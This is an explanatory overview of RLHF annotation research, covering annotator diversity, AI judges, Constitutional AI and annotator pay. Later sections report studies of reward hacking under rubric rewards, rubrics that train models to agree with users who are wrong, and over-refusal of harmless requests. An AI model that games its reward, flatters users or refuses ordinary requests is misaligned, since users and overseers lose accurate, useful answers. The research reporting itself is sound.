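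Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, ran this experiment with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender on toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (whether the answer recognises the user's feelings), which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters, sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy, so they ranged from kind to vicious. All participants drew from the same pool of 1,761 answers, so differences between groups do not come from the topics.

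Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, according to the paper. The 18% is a reduction in odds, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. If 40% of women agree that an answer is toxic, the odds are 40 to 60, and reducing them by 18% means that about 35% of men agree. The next table shows this difference and two others, along with the gaps between the models the researchers then trained.

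| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in the odds of a higher rating | Gap between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men against women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 3.4 points more toxic |
| Conservatives against liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 5.0 points less aware |
| Black against White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 4.7 points less aware |

Most group differences were too small to detect. The researchers estimated 70 differences across the five qualities, and seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four, but five of the seven were strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any quality, and neither politics nor ethnicity had a detectable effect on toxicity ratings.

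To measure the effect on training, Ali and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The two groups in each comparison contributed equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o mini then scored the trained models' answers. The three gaps in the table are averages over the seven models, and all are statistically significant.

The last two rows seem contradictory, because conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet models trained on their ratings showed less of it. One possible reason is that generous raters distinguish less between good and bad answers. Another is that the AI judge, GPT-4o mini, may score emotional awareness more as liberal and White participants do, which by itself would raise the scores of models trained on their ratings. Two human experts checked 50 of the judge's scores and agreed with 85% of them, but the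 researchers did not ask each group to rate the finished models. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of group changes a model, but it does not establish that one group's ratings produce a better model.

People within a group also disagreed substantially. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity ratings, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group, and 0.38 among both women and men. Hiring equal numbers of men and women would therefore balance a small average difference, but most of the disagreement would remain.

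### Combining the ratings

Ali and colleagues found larger effects when they kept the participants the same and changed how they combined the ratings. The table shows how much each method lowered toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
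| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One participant's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every annotator's rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among annotators carries useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

The amount of data may explain part of the difference. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers, so keeping every rating gave the models more to learn from. The researchers do not describe a test that held the amount of data constant. The unanimous method had the least data, because participants disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, which left about 260.

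The result for averaging is more informative, because averaging and majority voting both produce one label per answer. Averaging cut toxicity 45% more than voting did, although it also hides who disagreed with whom. With about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, many votes must have ended in ties, which the researchers broke at random. If three people rate an answer 2, 4 and 5, the vote may return any of the three ratings, while the average rounds to 4. This would explain why majority voting did little better than picking one participant at random. The experiment therefore supports using all the information in the ratings, but is weaker evidence that minority opinions specifically made the models safer.

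Coarser ratings also made the training less effective. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to agree or disagree, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242, though this version also left out neutral ratings and so had less data. The training algorithm mattered even more. In models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

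All of these figures come from prompts about gender and from starting models whose makers had removed or left out safety training. Such models are quite toxic to begin with, which leaves more room for reduction, so the effects might be much smaller in an ordinary chatbot.

### Letting different people choose the model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied a much wider range of people and topics. (This team is separate from the Kirk and colleagues who compared the diversity of answers after SFT and RLHF.) They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers. They chose the subjects themselves, but the researchers asked for some conversations about the participants' values and some about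 issues that divide their communities.

Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little variation. Matching a person's values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely. People broadly agree that a chatbot should be accurate, so the choice of annotators probably matters most for the other things people want from it.

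The models' rankings changed with who scored them. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among American participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, because random samples of 100 people could not clearly separate the top ten models. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while the reverse was true of Claude 2.

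Kirk and colleagues simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative sample, took the model that panel scored highest on average, and checked how much the rest of the population liked it. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Panels made up only of men, only of White people or only of people aged 45 and over tended to choose models that suited people outside those groups less well.

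In the American sample, the population as a whole liked the models chosen by a panel of 100 White people at least as much as those chosen by a representative panel, but non-White participants were worse off with the White panel's choices. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have seen no reason to change the panel.

Even the most popular model in the American sample was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25% by chance. These simulations chose among finished models rather than training new ones, so they are indirect evidence about training. But they suggest that a better panel cannot by itself make one model suit everyone.

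### Why a wider pool needs more varied answers

Annotators can express a preference only between the answers they see. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some annotators would prefer a reply that draws on the person's faith. If all the candidate replies are secular, they can't express that preference, however carefully the developer selected them.

In the formula that Sharma and colleagues used to audit preferences, a trait cancels out if both answers have it to the same degree. Its weight then doesn't affect anyone's choice, so no number of such comparisons can reveal that weight.

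*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people by the polling company YouGov, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B and three answers the researchers had selected. For most requests, the three selected answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from economic and physical security, which the survey calls survival values, to self-expression.

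People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 models, whose English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. By the researchers' measure, those answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The main analysis excluded every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. It therefore shows which values people favoured when they picked one of the other answers, but not how often they would prefer a traditional answer to what a chatbot already gives them.

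Answers drawn from the same model vary little in the values they express. When models wrote four answers to a request, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. In a dataset of 10,000 such sets, about 1,500 would include a traditional answer, and researchers could use only those to measure how much annotators wanted one.

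To address this, the team asked one model for all four answers together and instructed it to "represent diverse values". The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling because each answer makes similar ones less likely. It raised the shares to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither. This fits the finding from verbalized sampling that models can produce varied answers they rarely give by default.

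To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets from PRISM's prompts. One contained independent answers from a single Llama model, another the original answers from PRISM's 21 models, and the third answers drawn from a single model with the new sampling method. In all three, a GPT-4o judge chose the answer that better fitted a target value, such as traditional values. The researchers then tried to move two Llama models towards each target, using SFT, DPO, GRPO or examples in the prompt.

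With independent answers, even from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the target value only about half the time, no better than chance. With the new sampling method, they won about 70–90% of the time. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. This would be a serious weakness in a study of real people's preferences, but here it is useful because it keeps the annotator constant, so only the candidate answers differ. The test does not show how much real annotators, who are less consistent and care about many things at once, would gain from the method.

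The team used it to collect Community Alignment, the dataset in which the later Meta audit found the weakest preference for agreement with users. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, a separate group from the survey participants. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about the same answers, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt.

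### Whose opinions early chatbots expressed

Concern about the range of views in fine-tuned models goes back to the first commercial ones. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, and compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their measure for a question with $N$ ordered answers is

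$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale needed to turn the model's distribution of answers into the group's. Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and half answers "a fair amount", the next of four options. A model that always answers "a great deal" must move half of its probability by one step, so its score is $1-0.5/3$, or 0.83.

The table compares an OpenAI base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

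| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The fine-tuned model in this study resembled every group in the table less than the base model did, but the drop was smaller for liberals and people with high incomes. People often summarise the study as showing that human feedback moved models towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, which is true only in relative terms.

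The general fall seems to come from a loss of variety in the model's answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 assigned more than 99% of the probability to one answer, while people in every group were divided. For example, it expressed near-unanimous approval of President Biden, which exaggerated even his supporters' views. The reweighting formula predicts this effect when a model is strongly optimised towards a majority preference.

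Santurkar and colleagues point out that the data and annotators behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public, so the study cannot establish that the annotators caused the shift. The groups the fine-tuned models resembled most did, however, look similar to the mostly young contractors who worked on InstructGPT. A fine-tuned model from AI21 Labs still resembled the base models, so fine-tuning does not always produce the shift. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved its match with that group slightly, but the gaps between groups remained.

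### Training that keeps disagreement

MaxMin-RLHF avoids relying on a single reward model by sorting annotators into groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a method that needs neither groups nor a record of who made each choice. It trains several reward models, $r_1$ to $r_k$, with weights $w_1$ to $w_k$ that sum to one. The share of this weighted set that prefers answer A to answer B is

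$$\hat p=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A)>r_j(B)]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if reward model $j$ scores A higher and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated if $\hat p$ equals $p$, the share of annotators who prefer A, for every pair. In practice, the researchers aim to keep the average of $(\hat p-p)^2$ below some small number $\varepsilon$.

If 60% of annotators prefer A, reward models with 60% of the weight should prefer it too. The developer trains a separate language model on each reward and can choose one at random to answer each user, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Users then get A about 60% of the time, even under strong optimisation, compared with 98% in the earlier example of a single model at $\beta=10$.

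Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with every $p$ known. Approximate calibration requires few reward models, however many annotators there are, for the same reason that an opinion poll can use a small sample. If each annotator has a consistent reward function, the reward functions of $k$ annotators drawn at random reproduce any split with an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five reward functions therefore bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme preferences with only a limited loss of calibration.

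Their practical method builds the set one reward model at a time, training each new one on the disagreement that the earlier ones do not account for. On four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of people, two to four reward models matched the annotators' splits better than any single reward model that picks one winner per pair. That baseline is easy to beat, because for a 60/40 split, picking a winner gives a squared error of 0.16, while guessing 50/50 gives 0.01. The comparison is still relevant because a heavily optimised chatbot behaves almost as if each pair had one winner.

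Halpern and colleagues tested the reward models but did not fine-tune chatbots on them. They suggest three ways to use the resulting models: show the user several answers or a merged one, let the user choose a model, or pick a model at random. For highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer. The method also needs several judgements on each comparison, while most comparisons in InstructGPT's data had only one.

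A deeper limitation is that splits do not show which preferences belong to the same person. If half of annotators prefer religious answers and half prefer short ones, they may be the same people or different people. A calibrated set could therefore combine preferences that no actual annotator holds together.

### Experts and lay annotators

Preserving every opinion makes less sense when a question has a right answer and only some annotators know it. None of these experiments trains one model on experts' judgements and another on lay people's, so the evidence for using experts is indirect. It includes the gap that Hosking and colleagues found between researchers and crowdworkers in spotting errors.

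A developer who replaces one expert with several cheaper lay annotators can recover some accuracy by taking a majority vote. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine about 90%. Extra votes add little when annotators make the same mistakes because they fall for the same confident tone. Voting can even lower accuracy when each annotator is usually wrong, as might happen with a persuasive falsehood. If each is right only 40% of the time, again with independent mistakes, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

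*REALM* (2026) keeps track of which annotator gave each label in SFT data, instead of reducing the labels to a majority vote. It estimates each annotator's expertise, without needing a separate set of correct answers, and takes this into account in training. The method suits facts better than values, because it could mistake a consistent minority opinion for a lack of skill.

### What the annotators are for

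A developer can hire experts, a representative sample or people who share the company's views, and the right choice depends on what their judgements are supposed to contribute. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to review. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees. The next table sets out what follows from each role, with Coyne's examples.

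| Role | Suitable annotators | Meaning of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Error | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly error | Whether a medication dose is correct |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Part of what the developer wants to know | Whether quoting offensive song lyrics is offensive |
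| Authority | A random, representative sample | A conflict to settle fairly | Whether to take a stance on a political controversy |

InstructGPT's developers fairly clearly used annotators as an extension of their own judgment. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so it made sense to select contractors who agreed with them. Anthropic's early work came closer to using annotators' judgments as evidence, because the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

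A company that rejects annotators for disagreeing with its staff cannot also claim that those who remain represent the public. Coyne warns that such a claim could make the company seem less responsible for harmful answers than it is. Vague instructions are also a problem, because an annotator told only to reward harmless answers may apply company policy, community standards or a personal view, and the reward model learns from a mixture of all three.

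The same distinction affects how to interpret the experiment by Ali and colleagues. If toxicity is a fact that some people detect better than others, a less toxic model is an improvement. If it depends on a community's standards, the developer first has to say which community, and a lower score from an AI judge is not enough to show that the model has improved. If the participants have authority, even a representative sample may not be enough, because Coyne argues that the developer must also have agreed to accept its decision.

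Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities, so that pharmacists might check doses while a random sample of the public decides how a chatbot handles political disputes. This is an argument about good design, and no experiment has shown that it produces better models. It would also cost more, and the developer would still have to combine the results into one model. Someone would have to decide how much weight each quality gets, and Coyne notes that this raises the same question of whether developers, experts or the public should make the decision.

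## Experiments that replace human annotators with AI judges

A developer that hires annotators only to apply its own judgement to more answers could instead write that judgement down as instructions for a language model, called an AI judge. The judge compares or scores answers, and its verdicts replace human comparisons in training. AI labels are much cheaper and avoid the errors human annotators make when they get tired or misremember the instructions. But the results depend heavily on how the instructions are worded and on the judge's own tendencies.

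### From written principles to a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the approach in *Constitutional AI* to make a model less harmful without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, one of which is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. It then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating both steps several times. For example, when asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then replaced this with a warning about privacy and the law. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a new model on the rewritten answers.

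In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each of about 183,000 provocative prompts. The researchers gave another language model each pair along with one of the principles, and used the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as the label. They then trained a reward model on these labels and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

Using probabilities as labels affects how far apart the reward model scores two answers. A probability of 60%, like a 60/40 split among annotators, sets a target gap of 0.41, while 99% sets a target of 4.6. When the judge reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap to at most 0.41. Too much training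 still made the model scold users or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some of the principles seemed to help.

Many later methods use detailed rubrics instead of general principles. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and writes 7 to 20 criteria for marking other answers. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge then marks new answers against the rubric, and the mark is the reward.

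### Models trained on human and AI judgements

Anthropic's AI-feedback models did better than its human-feedback models in tests with crowdworkers, but the instructions had changed as well as the judge. The crowdworkers who supplied the human harmlessness data had compared answers only for harm, which rewarded evasion. Those who tested the finished models were told to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive reply, so they judged the human-feedback models by a standard that was not used to collect those models' harmlessness data.

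Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more controlled comparison at Google. Using existing pairs of answers, including those in HH-RLHF, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from the company's PaLM 2. Human evaluators then judged the language models trained with each reward model.

| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
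| Preferred to the SFT model, summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Preferred to the SFT model, helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators had no significant preference between the model trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels, for either summaries or helpful dialogue. The gain in harmlessness from AI labels was substantial, but evaluators marked each answer only as harmless or harmful, so a model could score well by refusing. There is little evidence on accuracy. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, when the other model did not. But a blind ranking of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference.

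OpenAI's experiment measured refusals as well as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into statements that a judge could mark as true or false, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or criticises the user. They added the results to an ordinary reward for helpfulness:

$$R=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

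Here $\phi_i$ is mainly the judge's probability that statement $i$ is true. The researchers chose the weights $w_i$ so that answers following the policy would outrank the others. For comparison, they trained another model on ratings from annotators who had spent several months labelling similar prompts under similar instructions. Members of the research team then evaluated the models without knowing which was which.

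| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| AI judge with written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with the AI judge was more useful but less safe than the one trained on human ratings. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real conversations, automatic grading found unsafe content in about 4% of the AI-judged model's answers and 0.2% of the human-rated model's. A developer more worried about dangerous answers than about needless refusals could reasonably choose the human ratings.

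The refusals may come more from gaps in the training data than from the annotators' preferences. After a first round of training on the annotators' ratings, the model refused every harmless request in the test. Mu and colleagues found that the data had too few examples of low-rated refusals to harmless requests, and they had to fix the data. The AI method avoided this gap because the researchers generated good and bad answers of every required kind for each prompt. Some of its advantage therefore comes from covering the required kinds of answers better, which a developer could also do with human annotators.

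### Where judges and people disagree

More recent studies compare AI judges' choices directly with human ones. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the answers in 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The researchers left out questions with an objectively correct answer. The judges agreed with the human choices about 70% of the time.

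This agreement rate is close to the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors. But an AI judge's disagreements can do more damage, because a single judge tends to make the same mistake on every similar pair.

Some disagreements between the AI judges and people were systematic. Fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request gave an answer about six percentage points less of an advantage with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. All three AI judges favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that accepted uncertainty. GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Wedgwood and colleagues think part of this gap comes from differences in how the answers handled inappropriate requests, rather than from favouritism towards familiar writing.

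AI judges agree with human annotators more when the question is narrower. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge decided whether an answer committed one particular violation. It matched human annotators 86.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators matched each other. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) similarly found that written guidelines for each response brought a safety judge's scores closer to human scores.

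Judges also have biases unrelated to content. Many favour whichever answer appears in a particular position. Developers can correct for this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. If a judge gives an answer an 80% chance of being the better one when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, the averaged label is 60%. Lee and colleagues used this correction and found that the bias was worse in smaller judge models.

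Reversing the order of the answers does not correct a preference for long ones, and this preference does not always come from the judge. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. With half of them swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet longer answers still tended to get higher rewards. Poor labels can therefore produce a length bias even if nobody prefers long answers. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to find the directions inside open-weight judges that are responsible for position and length bias, and to switch them off. The same method could also strengthen these biases.

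AI judges' preference for predictable text could be a more serious problem for output diversity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research in which judges scored predictable text higher than people did, and this preference explained much of the judges' apparent bias toward their own writing. If fine-tuning strengthened the preference, each generation of models could train the next to write even more predictably.

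The study tested this in September 2026 with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the models wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. After SFT and DPO, the OLMo-2 stories were 7–9% less surprising per token, as measured by an outside model, than the base model's stories, and the Zephyr stories were 24–25% less surprising.

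The judges changed much less. When the researchers asked which story was better, they estimated that no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, although growth of up to about five points remained possible for the most different pairs. The experiment used only ten writing prompts and compared stories from different training stages, so it cannot distinguish a preference for predictability from a preference for the style of a particular stage. It also did not test whether judges favour writing by models from their own family.

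When asked which story was more creative, the trained judges were more influenced by length than the base models were, and most were more influenced by position. They also could not reliably tell a story from the same words in random order. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time when asked which was more creative, but chose the real story 88% of the time when asked which was better. Changing one word in the instructions can therefore determine whether a small judge's verdicts are meaningful.

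Wu also tested whether AI judges stick to their choices better than people do. When 50 participants were shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, they noticed the switch in 9% of trials. Most of the 15 AI judges nearly always corrected the same kind of mistake while their earlier reasoning was still in view. But when the user openly pressed them to change a verdict, the typical judge changed it 91% of the time. Ordinary training records the first verdict without challenging it, so neither result means that the recorded labels were wrong.

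### What a rubric leaves out

Rubrics break a vague judgement into questions that a judge can answer more reliably, but the model learns to satisfy the questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with this reward:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks criterion $k$ as met and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2. An answer that meets the first two earns a reward of 0.8. Adding a paragraph that meets the third raises the reward to 1, even if the paragraph also contains a false claim that no criterion covers.

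One experiment compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three leading models. With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On medical questions, the share of the weak judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge's typical errors were crediting an answer that made only one of two required points, or giving credit for something the answer only implied.

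A stronger judge did not solve the problem of omissions. Judges that used the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, while judges without the rubric preferred the model before training. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. These judges were all AI models, so people might weigh the changes differently. Still, the result is a reason to measure accuracy separately when training on rubrics, because answers can score higher while making more false claims.

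### Rubrics that reward agreement

A rubric can also favour agreement with the user even if agreement is not a stated goal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited preference data and found only a modest human preference for agreement. In the same study, they tested whether rubrics based on attractive values would make a model more sycophantic.

The researchers began with 3,602 values and groups of values identified in real conversations with AI. A language model rated how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. The researchers then tested 200 candidates on 20 pairs of answers, asking which answer a judge committed to the value would choose. From the 50 values that most favoured the sycophantic answer, they selected 20 that covered different themes, including empathy, supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony.

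Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value. The request did not mention sycophancy, but many of the rubrics in effect rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalised those that challenge the user's position. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that suppressed it and rewarded its opposite, such as honest criticism.

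The researchers trained 40 copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, each with a different rubric, and one more with a neutral rubric. For each prompt, each model wrote eight answers, GPT-OSS-120B scored them from 1 to 5, and GRPO made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but training did not use the human preferences in those datasets. After 1,000 training steps, a separate grader measured how often each model agreed with users when it should have corrected or questioned them.

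| Rubric | Unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

Emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more unwarranted agreement than suppressing them. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It had grown from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and showed no sign of levelling off, so longer training might have widened it.

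The comparison with the neutral rubric is more relevant to a developer who just wants a supportive chatbot. Emphasising a value added about two points relative to that rubric. The rest of the gap arose because the suppressed rubrics actively rewarded correction. A typical value would probably add less than two points, since the researchers had searched for values likely to cause sycophancy. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some increased unwarranted agreement and others, such as intellectual objectivity, reduced it.

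The experiment shows that a judge's rubric can make a model more sycophantic without any human comparisons. It cannot show how often this happens in commercial training, and it used only one small model and one training algorithm. The effect was modest, which is somewhat surprising given how directly some rubrics called for agreement.

### Whose biases the judge applies

The best argument for AI judges is that people can read and correct their instructions. Some of OpenAI's annotators favoured answers that referred users at risk of self-harm to an American suicide hotline, which is useless to people elsewhere. Correcting that preference in human data often means collecting new labels, whereas a developer can change a written rule and run the judge again. Bai and colleagues also argue that written rules are more transparent, because people can read 16 principles but can't work out the combined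 effect of tens of thousands of private comparisons.

The principles are not neutral just because people can read them. Anthropic's researchers say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group should redevelop them. Claude's rubric for social harmony shows how a reasonable value can become an instruction to leave errors uncorrected. A flawed rule like this affects every label, while an annotator with the same view affects only their own comparisons. In Coyne's terms, an AI judge extends the judgement of whoever wrote the rules, and its verdicts are not evidence of what the public wants.

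The judge's ratings also reflect preferences that nobody wrote down. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes using several different judges during training, which should reduce the influence of any one model's biases. Using several judges would do less to reduce biases they share, and it would not make up for a criterion missing from the rubric.

Human labels can reveal some of these biases, but only if the labels are sound. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that a judge's high agreement with people's recorded choices is meaningless when those choices do not reflect real preferences. Mixing human and AI labels has the same limit. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) did better than a simple mixture by using human labels to estimate and correct the judge's bias,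 but this correction brings the judge closer to the annotators, including any preference they have for confident errors.

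## How pay, time limits and monitoring affect annotators' judgements

Human labels can correct an AI judge only if the annotators chose them carefully, which takes time. An annotator paid per comparison earns more by skimming two long answers than by checking their claims. The company sees which answer the annotator chose, but not how much thought went into the choice. It could check labels on photographs of cats against the truth, but many preference questions have no known answer, so an unusual choice may reflect carelessness or just an unusual taste.

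A company pays annotators for effort it cannot observe. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, with the company as the principal and the annotator as the agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use principal–agent theory in *How Humans Help LLMs* to work out how a company should check and pay its annotators.

### What a company can learn by checking

In their model, an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The usual way to estimate $\eta$ is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer in a pair, and the expert and a careful annotator each choose it with that probability. The annotator and the expert then agree with probability

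$$\frac{1}{2}+2\eta\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Comparing annotators' answers with an expert's is almost useless for detecting guesswork on pairs that divide people fairly evenly. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. On a pair that splits people 95 to 5, the figures are 90.5% and 50%.

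Liu and colleagues estimated how many checks it takes to tell a fully careful annotator from a somewhat careless one. In three of four preference datasets, it took 100 to 500 checks per annotator, even with an ideal test that is given how people would split on every pair. If annotators complete 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that can pay for several hundred expert checks on each annotator could have the experts do the comparisons instead.

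The researchers propose showing annotators some pairs twice instead, so that differences in taste don't matter. The probability that an annotator gives the same label both times is

$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is how often a careful annotator is so undecided that they guess. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator is consistent on 95% of repeated pairs, and one who is careful on half of them is consistent on 72.5%.

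Consistency checks catch careless annotators only if they answer at random. Someone who saves time by always choosing the longer answer is consistent and passes every check. This shortcut also does more damage than guessing. If half of all judgements are random, each of two equally good answers still wins half the time. If that half always goes to the longer answer instead, it wins 75% of comparisons, and training at $\beta=10$ shifts the model from an even split between the two answers to more than 99.99% for the longer one.

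### Pay that depends on the checks

Suppose that judging a share $\eta$ of a batch carefully takes effort that the annotator values at $20\eta^2$ dollars, and that the annotator could earn \$80 elsewhere in the same time. Suppose also that each extra percentage point of careful work is worth 36 cents to the company. The value of the effort needed for an extra point rises with $\eta$ and reaches 36 cents at 90%, so the company should aim for 90%. If the company pays a flat fee, the annotator has no incentive to judge any of the batch carefully and will do best by answering at random.

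Liu and colleagues give a simple alternative for annotators who care only about their average pay. The company pays a base amount plus $b$ times the share of repeated pairs that the annotator labels consistently, with

$$b=\frac{2E'(\eta^*)}{c}$$

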